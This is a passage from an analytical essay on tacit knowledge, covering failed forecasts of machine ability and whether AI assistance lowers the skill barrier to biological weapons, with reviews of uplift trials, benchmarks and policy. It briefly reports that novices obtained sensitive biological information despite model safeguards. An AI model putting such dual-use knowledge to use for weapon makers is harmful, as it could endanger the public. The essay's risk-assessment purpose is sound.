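Of the people in the table, Collins did the most to rank the obstacles, and he thought collective tacit knowledge was the most lasting one. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his 2010 book, he says that people cannot spell out this kind of knowledge "as far as we can foresee". He means that small steps from present knowledge won't make this possible, though a genius might explain social life tomorrow. He adds that there is "no prophecy in the book", so it would be unfair to treat him as having said "never".

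Machines acquired social and bodily skills in nearly the opposite order. They were driving members of the public through traffic by 2020 and passing for human in short conversations by 2025, but in 2026 the robot models tested in RoboDojo still could not plug in a charger.

Handwork might be hard for machines because part of it is social. Collins stresses that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. In his example of a master baker, machines can do much of the work, but judging how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal takes collective knowledge. This may be true of bread, and perhaps of embroidery. It doesn't explain the difficulty with the charger, because whether a plug is in its socket doesn't depend on custom.

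A better defence is that Collins was ranking what people could explain, not forecasting what machines would do first. He expected that any route to collective skill would be a scientific explanation of the social. Nobody has produced such an explanation, yet machines have acquired a good part of the skill from text and recordings, much as Lowney's objection to Collins would suggest. The ranking may still be right about what people can explain, but it has been a poor guide to what machines can do.

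Collins's own research on expertise gave a reason to expect this. Its central idea, as Collins describes it, is that language in some senses "contains practice". Someone who spends long enough immersed in a group's talk can pass as a full member, at least when members test them by conversation. If talk carries that much of a group's knowledge, a program that learns from enormous amounts of writing should pick up a lot of it. There is no comparable record of what hands feel. The amount of recorded practice therefore predicts the order of events better than the distinction between social and bodily skill.

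### Forecasts that machines missed

Enthusiasts made the opposite mistake just as confidently. Simon's 1957 forecast about chess was off by thirty years. In the same talk, he predicted that within ten years computers would write music that critics would find aesthetically valuable. His best-known forecast, which Brey dates to 1965 and Muehlhauser to 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

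In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve working in rough, irregular surroundings or dealing with others face to face. His timeline for what machines could do was much too early, but he saw that manual work in varied surroundings would be among the last things they took over.

I. J. Good, who was right about Go, guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the most difficult problems of science by 1978. In 1970 he moved the date for a machine that far surpasses every human intellect to about 1994, give or take ten years. Other famous examples are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth four, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains other plain errors. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer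 scientists, 42 per cent thought that computers with adult human intelligence were more than fifty years away, and 27 per cent expected them within twenty.

Armstrong and colleagues analysed 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' forecasts and 27 for everyone else's. Over a third of all the forecasts put the event 15 to 25 years after they were made. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that dates are hard to predict partly because people can estimate how long a job will take if it needs only effort, but not if it needs a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, since nobody in 2014 could have said when it would be solved. Hut and Coulom had a similar difficulty, because they had watched Go programs improve slowly and could not have known when someone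 would find a much better method.

The best-known recent error is Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists. In 2016 Hinton, one of the creators of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training them. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, although he allowed that it might take ten (quoted in Inside Story). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on the stage objected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10 per cent, and that there is a shortage of them.

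Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice was bad, but the prediction is harder to judge. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and the number of jobs doesn't show whether radiologists or machines read scans better. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives several reasons why the profession survived, few of which depend on tacit skill. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes perform procedures. Demand rose too, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce, so radiologists' case loads grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. Hinton had generalized from one task to a whole occupation, much as Dreyfus had generalized from one kind of program to all digital computers.

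### What the early successes had in common

Susskind suggests that economists should ask whether a task is "routinisable" instead of whether people can state its rules. A task is routinisable if somebody can compose a routine that lets a machine do it, whether or not people do it that way. This is the right question, but the paper leaves open how to recognise such a task before a machine has done it.

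The five cases suggest some reasons why these arguments failed or held up. There were plenty of recordings of people doing the task for handwriting, traffic and conversation, and Go could be simulated perfectly with little computation. A computer could score attempts using the label on a digit or the result of a game. In conversation, it could score guesses at the next word but not the quality of a reply. Mistakes mattered little in a game or a chat, and the cheque reader could leave doubtful amounts to a clerk.

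Machines did not need all of these. AlphaGo Zero managed without human games, and language models learned to write without a simulated world. The successes shared a great deal of practice, from either human examples or simulation, and a score that a computer could calculate. Tolerance of error seems to have affected when people allowed a machine to do the job more than when it learned how. Google began its driverless car project in 2009, but the cars did not carry the public without a driver until 2020, because a mistake could kill someone. Most handwork falls short on every condition. Robot recordings are scarce, simulators get friction wrong, a person has to check the result, and one slip can ruin a job of fifty steps.

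Similar conditions help human experts. According to a list that Armstrong and colleagues reproduce from research on expert judgement, experts do well at repetitive tasks with feedback and objective checks, and poorly at unique tasks without them. Forecasting AI offers hardly any feedback, which may be why the experts' predicted dates were no better than anyone else's.

With only five cases, several other explanations would fit equally well. Apple's results with newer general-purpose models suggest that a shortage of recorded practice may limit robots less than it once did.

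### How far to trust the scores

The cases in the table are biased towards machine successes. Handwriting, Go, driving and conversation are well-known examples largely because machines learned to do them after people had said they couldn't. Hardly anyone quotes a sceptic from 1965 about something machines still can't do. Such arguments have probably held up better than the table suggests.

Collections of optimistic forecasts have a similar fault. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the 65 forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger had interviewed. The contractors who gathered the forecasts worked for an institute that one of those futurists had helped found. Researchers with other contacts might have found different forecasts.

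The last column of the table can mislead too. Every settled claim from before 2000 took at least 19 years to settle, while the four later ones took between 2 and 22. Progress may well have sped up, but part of this pattern would appear even if it hadn't, because a claim from 2014 can be listed as settled in 2026 only if it took twelve years or less. Claims that take longer are still open.

Whether an argument failed also depends on what counts as doing the task. Machines could drive two years after Autor and colleagues wrote about driving if the desert race counts, but only after seventeen if the car has to carry the public through traffic. They can hold a conversation if five minutes with a student judge is enough, but not if a physicist questions them for an afternoon. People on both sides have changed their criteria afterwards. Collins moved from fluency to truthfulness and speech, and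 Hinton from the work of radiologists to reading images.

Armstrong and colleagues advise judging a prediction only by what the person wrote at the time, because people misremember their own forecasts as better than they were. That works when the wording was definite, as it was in Hut's and Coulom's predictions.

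## Why might tacit skill hold back weapon makers who have AI?

In the five earlier cases, people asked whether a machine could do a task itself. With biological weapons, the more pressing question for now is whether a machine can help a person who lacks the skill. A machine may be able to do one and not the other. KataGo usually plays Go better than any professional, but it can show only the moves it rates highest and its estimate of who is winning, so players have to work out the reasons themselves. Someone can also teach a skill without having it, as when a coach who has become too stiff to attempt a somersault corrects a gymnast's.

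This partly revives the unstated-rules argument, because a program that gives advice has to put it into words. If a novice needs to know something that nobody can put into words, the program can't explain it to them, even if it has learned it.

### Advising, watching and taking over

An AI system could make up for a person's lack of skill in three ways. The simplest is to answer questions, which helps only to the extent that the skill can be put into words. The system could also watch the person through a camera and correct mistakes. Less of the skill then has to be put into words, just as a driving instructor can say "more slowly" at the right moment without having a theory of clutch control. Third, the system could direct laboratory machines. The person would then need to learn much less, and success would depend more on what machines can do.

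In 2026 the third route is still limited. Drug companies already run automated laboratories, but experts have to recalibrate them for each new kind of work, Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI. Even the most sceptical specialists she interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots would eventually make expertise easier to transfer. Olvera adds that no legitimate automated laboratory would do the most dangerous parts of the work, but this assumes proper regulation, which is not yet in place. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of language models' hazardous knowledge, had warned that automation and outsourcing might remove some of the practical obstacles.

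Machines are further along with software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on specialised biological programs and found that they could manage the first steps of using them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who studies weapons programmes, argued in a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024) that new technologies do not remove the need for expertise, because each one requires new expertise. An agent that operates the new tool could supply some of that expertise, but the agents in the study managed only the first steps, and none of their tasks involved manual work.

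### The laser that nobody built from the papers

The classic evidence that written instructions are not enough comes from physics. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser after keeping it secret for two years. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how seven British laboratories learned to make one. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff with a laboratory that had a working laser.

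In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives an example of what a visitor to a laser laboratory learned. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put one heavy component on the bench, but the wire leading from it would then be too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would see the component held close to the laser on a metal frame.

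"Keep this wire short" would have been easy to write down, but people didn't know it needed saying. Often even the scientists with working lasers did not know which features mattered. A lack of know-how can also make a task look harder than it is. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of a metal part and left the impression that the shape had to be very exact. Another laboratory found the part impossible to make. A third filed it roughly to shape, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

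Rivalry also led scientists to leave out of their papers some knowledge they could have shared. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins did not claim that no laboratory could ever build the laser from publications, and he cautioned that his field was unusually well suited to showing the importance of tacit knowledge.

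The study's implications for AI are mixed. Telephone calls helped, even though they convey only words. Scientists also described two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed. A language model that has read everything about a procedure but never carried it out looks rather like that go-between. It may also have read what many practitioners wrote about their mistakes, which the go-between had not. Two anecdotes from the 1970s can't settle whether the lack of practice or the wider reading matters more.

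### Copying the bomb

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at Edinburgh, applied the argument to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that if designers retired without training successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented the bomb, and anyone who wanted one later would have to repeat something like the original invention.

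Their first piece of evidence, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), is that the original scientists badly misjudged the task. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the material was available. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many working on practical problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

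MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American designers, who said that newcomers needed about five years to become useful, even with the help of computer programs up to a million lines long. One had tried to write a secret textbook of the craft but couldn't. Many of the designers wanted to prevent a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress their own judgement. MacKenzie acknowledges this, but notes that even the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge.

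The most useful evidence comes from countries that tried to copy an existing bomb. Klaus Fuchs, the spy in Polanyi's story about the photographs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had several scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it took five years and ended up with a different design.

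These dates show that having a description did not save time. They give less support to the idea that personal contact is essential, because Britain had it and was no faster than the Soviet Union, which did not. France and China also succeeded without much contact with earlier designers, France in about five years and China in about nine. The comparison is rough because each country also had to produce the nuclear material, which may have taken most of the time. On this evidence, a lack of tacit knowledge delays a well-funded state but does not stop it. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi also accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

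Iraq showed that a country cannot simply buy the skill. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it had bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies and obtained relevant software, but it still had no nuclear bomb. MacKenzie gives a shortage of skilled staff as a main reason, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed Iraq's most likely source of material for one.

Governments can restrict nuclear weapons by controlling rare materials, but the starting materials for biological weapons occur in nature. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a paper by researchers at Los Alamos, therefore counts skill among the main barriers that keep novices from making biological weapons. Tacit skill matters more as a barrier in biology than in the nuclear case, and fewer other barriers would remain if AI reduced the need for it.

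### What held back biological programmes

In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on the subject, the physician Adalja (2015) credits another scholar, Kathleen Vogel, with identifying how much tacit knowledge biological weapons require. For years most experts had argued that attacks were only a matter of time, because biology was getting easier and the materials were everywhere. Adalja admits he made this argument himself in countless lectures. In 2008 an American commission predicted an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon, but no mass-casualty biological attack had happened by then.

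Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, compared large state programmes with smaller ones, including those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The same intangible obstacles held all of them back, and secrecy made them worse because people who must hide their work can't freely share what they learn.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026), an article in a Georgetown University journal, is the fullest recent statement of the argument that tacit skill might hold back weapon makers who have AI. "De-skilling" is the idea that a new technology lets untrained people do what once took experts. According to the article, people have made this claim about every advance in biotechnology since the 1980s and are now making it about AI.

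Its main evidence is two weapons that Soviet scientists designed at one institute and sent to other plants for production. The plants received samples and extensive written instructions, but could not make either weapon until the designers came to help. One of the weapons took five years to produce. After a visiting team filled the gaps in the plant's knowledge, the staff needed three more years of tests to adapt the process to their own equipment and conditions, and the result still differed from the original.

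Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people who think AI can supply tacit knowledge define it too narrowly, as a set of tips that someone could write down. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not realise that one of their habits is essential. Some is held by a team as a whole and is lost when the team breaks up. Some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A novice also cannot tell when an AI system's instructions contain a serious error, and even correct instructions would not give the novice the manual skill that comes with practice. Finally, turning a dangerous organism into a weapon takes further stages of development, each requiring different skills.

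### The case that the barrier is low

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper, that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They propose breaking a technical project down into elements of success, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, and asking whether a language model can describe each one in words. They found that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a test case in conversation, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person.

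The conversations are good evidence of what the models could say, but much weaker evidence of what a listener could then do, which is the point in dispute. Brent and McKelvey's historical case addresses that point more directly. In 2011 a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training used information from the internet to build a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's commentary on their paper, notes that the bomb-maker had to choose between methods and repeatedly deal with unexpected problems, not just follow instructions. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the relevant laboratory biology.

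He proves that one determined person can do such work without a teacher. But he seems to have acquired practical skill by trial and error rather than managed without it. We can also learn little from one success about how many others tried and gave up, since most of them would have gone unnoticed. And experience with chemicals may not carry over to living material. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination is often harmless in chemistry but can multiply in biology and ruin the work.

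Scientists at SecureBio, an American non-profit that works on biological risks, make a more careful argument. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on what they describe as about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They accept that some tacit knowledge is very hard to acquire, but they object that people treat everything from handling simple equipment to expert judgement as one barrier, when the time it takes to learn these skills varies enormously.

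| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so a lack of expert judgement may not prevent it, even if that judgement is hard to gain. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition in engineering biology.

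These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but not how fast someone could learn it alone, because most of those students had teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask. The times in the table are the scientists' own estimates. They seem plausible for the basic skills, and one of Olvera's readers, who had worked with DNA, thought she had exaggerated how much finesse ordinary laboratory work requires.

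### Where the two sides part

Some of the dispute is about what "tacit" means. Brent and McKelvey define knowledge as no longer tacit once somebody can express it, so every tip a model can give seems to lower the barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also counts habits, teamwork and organisation, which no list of tips can fully cover. Jia and colleagues distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge that resemble Collins's, but also ask how long each skill takes to learn and whether an attacker needs it. Those questions are more useful because people can agree on the answers without agreeing on a definition.

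The two sides also disagree less about how hard particular skills are than their titles suggest. The Soviet plant took three years to adapt a procedure to a new place, and SecureBio estimates that learning to do this takes months to years. The disagreement is about whether an attacker needs such slow skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that everyone has to adapt procedures, since no two laboratories have the same water, equipment or staff. Jia and colleagues reply, in effect, that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error, so a beginner can often get by without adapting them.

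How much skill an attacker needs depends on the outcome they want. The Soviet and American programmes aimed to supply armed forces with reliable weapons in quantity. Someone willing to accept a cruder result would need fewer skills, as with MacKenzie and Spinardi's crude nuclear device. The history of state programmes is therefore good evidence about states but weaker evidence about individuals. Outsiders can't easily check how little skill would be enough, because a full public account of the easiest route would be a set of instructions, so they have to rely on specialists, who disagree.

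It is also unclear how much a lack of skill contributed to the programmes' failures. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, *Barriers to bioweapons*, puts much of the blame on how people ran the American and Soviet programmes. Its chapters on them are subtitled "scientific progress, operational failure" and "failed integration" respectively. If management was the main problem, better technical advice would not have rescued them. But an individual has no departments to coordinate, and so avoids some of the difficulties that defeated large programmes, though they have to master every stage alone.

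The Soviet plants are the best evidence that skill mattered. They belonged to the same state programme as the institute and already had the instructions and samples, but they succeeded only after experienced people arrived. Aum Shinrikyo's failure is harder to interpret. Olvera says the cult had an estimated billion dollars and its own microbiologists, but its attempted biological attack harmed no one because its members lacked experience with the particular work. The reader who had worked with DNA called the failure "freakish incompetence" that others might not repeat. Secrecy and bad management could also explain it, and one case is not enough to tell these causes apart.

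All these programmes predate AI systems that can hold a conversation. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as what people can store, copy and transfer "by impersonal means, such as in written documents or computer files". A language model is a computer file, but a user can describe to it what went wrong and ask what to try next, which nobody could do with a Soviet instruction manual. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that its replies are still only explicit information. That is true, but the telephone calls that helped the laser builders also conveyed only explicit information. A better objection is that novices cannot spot bad advice. How much that matters depends on how often the advice is wrong and whether the work itself reveals a mistake in time to correct it, and both can change. The historical record is strong evidence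 that documents alone are not enough, but not that an adviser that answers questions or watches the work would also be inadequate.

The two sides recommend different precautions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favours export controls, which force a secret programme to piece together equipment that may not fit, and inspections, which can disrupt it even if they find nothing. The article warns against regulating AI on the basis of worst cases before anyone has studied how scientists use it. Brent and McKelvey want better tests of what models can explain, but concede that it may already be too late for these to help much. They also support limits on who can use the most powerful models. Governments could do all of this at once without first deciding how much the need for tacit skill holds weapon makers back.

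Much of the debate is about complete beginners, who may not be the people to worry about most. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay responding to a trial in which AI gave novices no significant advantage, argues that experts will benefit more from the models, and sooner. It adds that past attackers were not novices, and that the greater danger comes from people who have some training but lack particular pieces of knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that experts can judge an AI system's advice better than novices can, though they would still have to test it in the laboratory. People who already have the manual skills are more likely to be missing knowledge that an AI system can put into words.

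## What have trials of AI help in the laboratory found?

Researchers test how much a language model helps people who lack laboratory skill by giving some beginners AI and the internet, giving others the internet alone, and comparing what the two groups achieve. They call the difference uplift. Most of these experiments have used questions on a screen, where AI has helped a great deal. It has made much less difference in the few done in a wet lab, where people handle real biological samples.

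### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest wet-lab trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, an American non-profit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practice in the techniques involved. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

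The tasks were safe stand-ins for the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and get cells to produce a virus that cannot multiply on its own. Participants also did a warm-up task, measuring tiny volumes of liquid, and an extra task, measuring RNA.

The participants received only safety training and four hours of training in how to use language models. They had a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory, and a list of materials that included some they did not need. They had to find a method themselves, without asking anyone else for help, but they could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The scientists who checked the results did not know which group had produced them.

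Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The table shows the percentage of each group that succeeded, based on a summary by Active Site.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82 | 78 |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69 | 55 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 | 18 |
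| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18 | 12 |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10 | 7 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 7 |

AI seems to have helped most with the cells. The group that had it succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but reached it among the 128 people who came to nearly every session. The AI group's greater success with the cells partly explains its lead in producing the virus, because participants could attempt that task only after succeeding with the cells. Of those who qualified, about 26 per cent with AI and 21 per cent without it produced the virus.

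Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to struggle with the cell task because it takes tacit skill that people usually learn from a mentor, such as keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of those with neither AI nor a teacher succeeded. Both groups said their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, was YouTube, where a video can show a movement that the person performing it could not describe.

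### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so luck could easily have decided which group did better. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have had the higher rate, at 7.8 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher completion rates, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. A trial of this size had a good chance of detecting a difference that large but could easily miss a smaller one. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.5 per cent, the chance would still have been only 73 per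 cent. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable large numbers of beginners to do this work in eight weeks. It provides very little evidence about whether they helped somewhat, and even a modest effect could matter if many people tried.

The team also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone, the best guess is that 28 per cent would succeed with AI, but anything from 15 to 52 per cent is plausible. The team added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves a little less trust than the comparison they had registered in advance.

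They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people got through each one. The AI group led at 21 of them, all except completing the DNA task. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people reach a later step only by passing the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. They still suggest that AI helped people get started and get further. Some participants might have finished with more time, and a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks.

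Heavier use of the models made no clear difference to people's success with the cells. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model cannot judge how cells look without one. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became surer that it would have helped them.

A pilot study at Los Alamos had ten participants, all employees of the laboratory with no wet-lab experience. Five used only the internet, and the other five also used ChatGPT o1, an older OpenAI model. They had to get bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it, a common exercise that takes three days. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, the AI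 group would still come out at least that far ahead by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded, and either two or three without it (the paper's figures are inconsistent). Scientists helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot doesn't show what beginners could do alone.

The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted sound and video, expecting it to suit untrained people better than text. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found the sound and video version distracting and went back to reading. The text model they used instead made fewer such mistakes, but some of its answers were long enough to slow them down.

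### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the Active Site result is that advice can't replace hands-on practice. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND tested this explanation against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked closely at the DNA task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Before any handwork, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable method for joining them. They could make both choices at a computer, and all the necessary information was available in writing.

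Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of these as requesting the right ones, and 12 people went on to succeed. On that count, the success rate for the handwork was

12 / 56 ≈ 21 per cent.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of these used an unsuitable method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the rate becomes

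12 / 29 ≈ 41 per cent.

Forty-eight of the 60 people failed under both counts, but the recorded reasons differed. In the original count, four failed at planning and 44 at the bench, while in the new one, 31 failed at planning and 17 at the bench. Much of what looked like a lack of manual skill was therefore a lack of correct information, which a better model could supply. The models often gave wrong advice, but the problem was partly how people asked. Poorly written questions got worse answers, and beginners don't know which details to mention.

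The figure of 41 per cent may overstate beginners' manual skill, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. The other 31 might have done worse even with a workable plan. The figure could also be too low, since some of the 29 could have lost practice time by spending weeks on plans that could never have worked, and some could have followed bad advice about the handwork itself. Failures from either cause would count here as failures of manual skill. With only 29 people, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 26 to 59 per cent.

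If a better model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32 per cent of the AI group, compared with 18 per cent of the group that used only the internet. If the 31 who had planned badly had succeeded only half as often as the others, the total would have been about 18 people, or 24 per cent. In either case, most beginners would still have failed. Some improvement of this kind seems likely, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes.

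The reanalysis does not fully explain why AI made so little difference. The internet group had no AI to mislead it, yet did about as well at this task. Estimating the harm done by the bad advice would also require knowing how many people in the internet group had workable plans. The low success rate in producing the virus needs a separate explanation. SecureBio's scientists had argued a month earlier that people overrate the tacit-knowledge barrier, so the finding suits their view, but the participants' notebooks are better evidence of what they did than their requests for materials.

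### Better than virologists on a screen

Models were already beating specialists on written tests when the Active Site trial began. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, on which scores have kept rising. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives that model a score of about 61 per cent, against 21.6 per cent for experts. The tested version had its biological filters off, and the score excludes questions it refused to answer.

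A model's high score doesn't mean a beginner can get the same answers from it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. Scale AI, which published the study, says the gaps were largest on longer, more complex tasks. Most participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

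The multiplier starts from a low base. A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts accuracy at 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, which implies a ratio of 3.4. The models often did better alone than beginners did with their help, so beginners were not making full use of the models even on a task that involved no handwork.

Poor manual skill is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between about 4 times on a screen and 1.4 times at the bench. Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests also overstate the models' ability, because experts write the questions and use the right technical terms. A beginner at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, decide what is relevant and describe it, and then cannot easily tell whether the answer is sound. The two studies also used different people and tasks, so one cannot say exactly how much of the gap comes from manual skill and how much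 from the quality of the questions.

Experts should be better than novices at asking AI questions and checking its answers. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written plans. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic has since reported larger effects. In a 2025 test of its model Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates did nearly twice as well on a written virology task with AI as with the internet alone. In a 2026 test with 33 experts, plans written with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 without it, though the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. Because all of these tests assessed written work, they show that experts can write better plans with AI, but not whether those plans would work in a laboratory.

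### Reading a plate and choosing the next experiment

Liu, Ho and colleagues argue in *LifeSciBench* that most biology tests ask narrow questions of knowledge, whereas real research is often ambiguous. Several newer tests try to come closer to scientists' daily work. OpenAI published one of them, BioBasicsBench, on 6 November 2026. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes the test as 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. The data include microscope images, photographs of bacterial colonies and instrument readings, so the test covers some of the perceptual skill that biologists acquire through practice. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7 per cent of the available marks and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8 per cent.

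That is fast progress on something experts find hard to explain, but the remaining mistakes are quite basic. In one task, GPT-6 Astra told two patterns apart but then matched them to the wrong samples and chose the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was 12 per cent too high. OpenAI cautions that higher scores do not mean the model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory.

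Deciding what to do next seems harder still. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the information available at the time, and compared their choices with the scientists'. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted past results well but rarely chose the right next experiment. When given a one-sentence hint, the models often turned out to have the necessary knowledge.

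This resembles Dreyfus's complaint that a program needs someone else to pick out what is essential. But twenty decisions are a small sample, and the scores depend on treating each laboratory's own decision as the right one, when a different choice might have worked just as well.

### Forecasts that erred in both directions

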